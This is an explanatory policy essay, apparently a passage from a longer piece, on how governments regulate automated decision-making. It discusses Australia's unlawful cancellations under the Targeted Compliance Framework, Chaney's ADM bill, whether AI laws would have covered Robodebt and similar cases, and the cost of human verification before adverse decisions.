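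*Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (iTnews) reports that the information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four voluntarily disclosed doing so. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of a framework for automated decisions, which is one of its AI safety priorities, according to Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026).

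On September 7, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight with a power to override high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the government had still not committed to safeguards. That is too strong after the July announcement, although the government had offered only a plan to write rules. The government has a majority in the lower house, so Chaney's bill cannot pass without its support.

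Her main example is a tool that has set funding levels for older people's care at home since November 2025. Human assessors visited applicants and entered the data, and the tool then classified each person. Assessors could not change a classification they thought was too low, even if they had seen that a woman could no longer dress herself. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool. A partial fix was also in place by September, but Chaney said it covered only "clearly incorrect" cases.

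A power to override would have helped here, because the assessors had met the applicants and had information the tool lacked. A duty to check a disputed fact against another source would have helped Ruth more, but it is not among the safeguards Chaney lists.

The government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would expand automation by letting computers make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve discretion or judgment. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review.

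### The jobseeker penalties

Many Australians on unemployment benefits must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) uses a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, to set penalties for those who do not. Private employment companies record many of the failures, and Services Australia can reduce or cancel payments.

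Until April 2022, the law said an official "must" impose the penalty on a person who had repeatedly missed requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official had to consider both whether the excuse was reasonable and whether the penalty was appropriate. For example, a woman who missed a morning appointment but came in the same afternoon might have no reasonable excuse but still not deserve to lose her income.

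The computer system stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the system canceled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The person then had to go four weeks without benefits and reapply, losing at least A$1,430 at the rates the Ombudsman gave. The system canceled payments to 964 people before DEWR paused the cancellations in July 2024, and the Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful.

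An official had reviewed each of these cases and judged the excuse. But the system gave officials no way to choose a different penalty, and they did not consider whether to choose one. The mistake began when the law changed. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the automation worked, the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would require, and neither group changed the software.

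Shepparton News reported that some of those affected later had to produce detailed old documents to get their money back. In a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman recommended that DEWR watch for inconsistent decisions by the private employment companies.

On October 26, 2026, DEWR restarted two other penalties. It can again suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work, and cancel payments to people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The penalty that the Ombudsman found unlawful is still on hold. According to Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), DEWR expects to bring it back in early 2027, with human involvement where the law requires it.

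The restarted process does give notice before a payment stops. After a missed requirement, a person has five business days to give a valid reason or start complying. If she does neither, her payment stops. She then has four weeks to reconnect, counted from when she is told how, and gets the withheld money if she reconnects in time. DEWR says its notices now explain why it has set the requirement, what the person has to do and what will happen if they don't. It also says it has corrected the dates the system uses to count the four weeks.

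People who do not respond still lose their income, first temporarily and then permanently. An employment company must declare that it is satisfied a person refused work before it suspends their payment. This is better than no check, but the company might base its declaration on an entry in its own records. Calling the employer would verify the refusal independently.

The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objects that the government can now cancel payments without human oversight. The objection may be right, because DEWR describes the steps leading to a cancellation but not who, if anyone, makes the final decision. This matters beyond the 964 cases because DEWR canceled more than 80,000 payments under the restarted rules in a single year before the pause, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a joint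 statement by the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and other groups. Economic Justice Australia, one of those groups, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments canceled illegally, but the Ombudsman has not made a finding on anything like that scale.

The groups also report that callers to the national helpline routinely wait more than three hours. Someone who works part-time or is short of phone credit could easily spend much of her five days trying to get through.

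The 2022 law also required DEWR's head to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted one but delayed adopting it after the Robodebt inquiry, so that it would be consistent with the general framework the Attorney-General's Department was preparing. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have adopted its rules at once and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and had still not adopted it when the penalties resumed.

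### Whether a law on AI would have applied

Critics of AI laws argue that these laws would not have covered the best-known failures. The EU act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. According to one of its recitals, this excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The US memorandum has a similar exclusion. GDPR-style laws apply to any technology, but only if nobody was properly involved in the decision. The table applies both tests, inference and human involvement, to the earlier cases as if the laws had been in force where they occurred.

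| Practice | Counts as AI under the EU act | Decision made without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt from 2015: officers averaged annual income | No | No |
| Robodebt from 2016: the online system calculated debts | No | Often |
| MiDAS: automatic fraud findings | No | Yes |
| MiDAS: findings by staff who had to follow its rules | No | Arguable |
| Dutch tax office's risk model | Yes | Probably not |
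| HMRC's travel match | No | Arguable |

The critics are right about Robodebt and MiDAS. Dividing a total by 26, as Robodebt did, is not AI under either definition. The Dutch model is the only system in the table that an AI law would clearly cover, but the rule that turned a missing €500 into a €10,000 debt was an ordinary legal rule. Neither kind of law would have covered the first stage of Robodebt, although its debts were just as unlawful as the later ones.

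The argument is weaker for future systems. Agencies such as Nevada's now use language models to draft decisions, and an AI law could cover the whole system even if one step were simple averaging. But an agency could also try to avoid such a law by training a model to score claimants, having staff copy the result into a fixed table of points, and claiming that the table was not AI.

Some legislators have chosen broader terms. Australia's new privacy duty applies when a "computer program" makes a decision or substantially helps a person make one, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Privacy reforms* (2024). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a bill to replace the state's 2024 AI law, refers to technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate an output. Lord Sales, a British Supreme Court judge, also included simpler digital systems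 when discussing automated decisions in government, according to Burges Salmon.

Australia's Attorney-General's Department warned that a definition broad enough to cover every administrative action could burden agencies without clearly benefiting anyone. Most automated decisions in the Australian government come from fairly simple rules, and many are harmless, such as registering business names and approving low-risk noise certificates for drones.

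This is the main argument for laws based on risk. In Britain, the trade association techUK argued that most automated decisions are low-risk, such as faster logins and personalized services, and that strict safeguards should apply only to the rest. A learned model can also pick up a bias that nobody wrote into it, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular result, whereas anyone who obtains a fixed rule can read it. It therefore makes sense to require more testing for learned models than for fixed rules.

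But a biased model and a wrong fact are different risks and call for different safeguards. Tests on training data would not have shown when Ruth left the warehouse. A law could require those tests only for learned models and still require independent verification before any adverse action, whatever produced the finding.

### Cost and delay

Limiting verification to adverse actions would remove much of the expense. For example, if an agency makes a million automated decisions a year and each check takes half an hour of staff time at A$60 an hour, checking every decision would cost A$30 million. If 50,000 of those decisions reduce or stop a benefit, checking only those would cost A$1.5 million. Someone refused a drone certificate might need an official to check the decision, but an approval doesn't need confirming.

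The Australian Information Industry Association accepted much of this burden in its submission to the government. AIIA (2025) supported telling people when an automated system had helped make a decision about them, and publishing annual reports on error rates. It warned that too many notices could cause "notification fatigue", where people stop reading them. Claimants in Michigan, for example, could receive half a dozen notices about a single claim. An agency could reduce this problem by sending notices only when it proposes to take something away.

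Waiting also costs money, because the agency keeps paying people who may not be entitled. In Britain this cost would have been small. HMRC found about 9,300 people ineligible during its rollout, and paying each of them £27 a week for another month would have cost about £1.1 million, less than 2 percent of the £60 million that HMRC estimated it saved. HMRC could also have tried to recover those payments.

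The objection is stronger when the agency is unlikely to recover the money. With 30 days' notice, the criminals who registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses could have kept collecting payments until the notice ran out. In such cases, a law could let an agency hold a payment for a few days if an official had specific evidence about that claim, and require it to release the money if nobody confirmed the evidence in that time.
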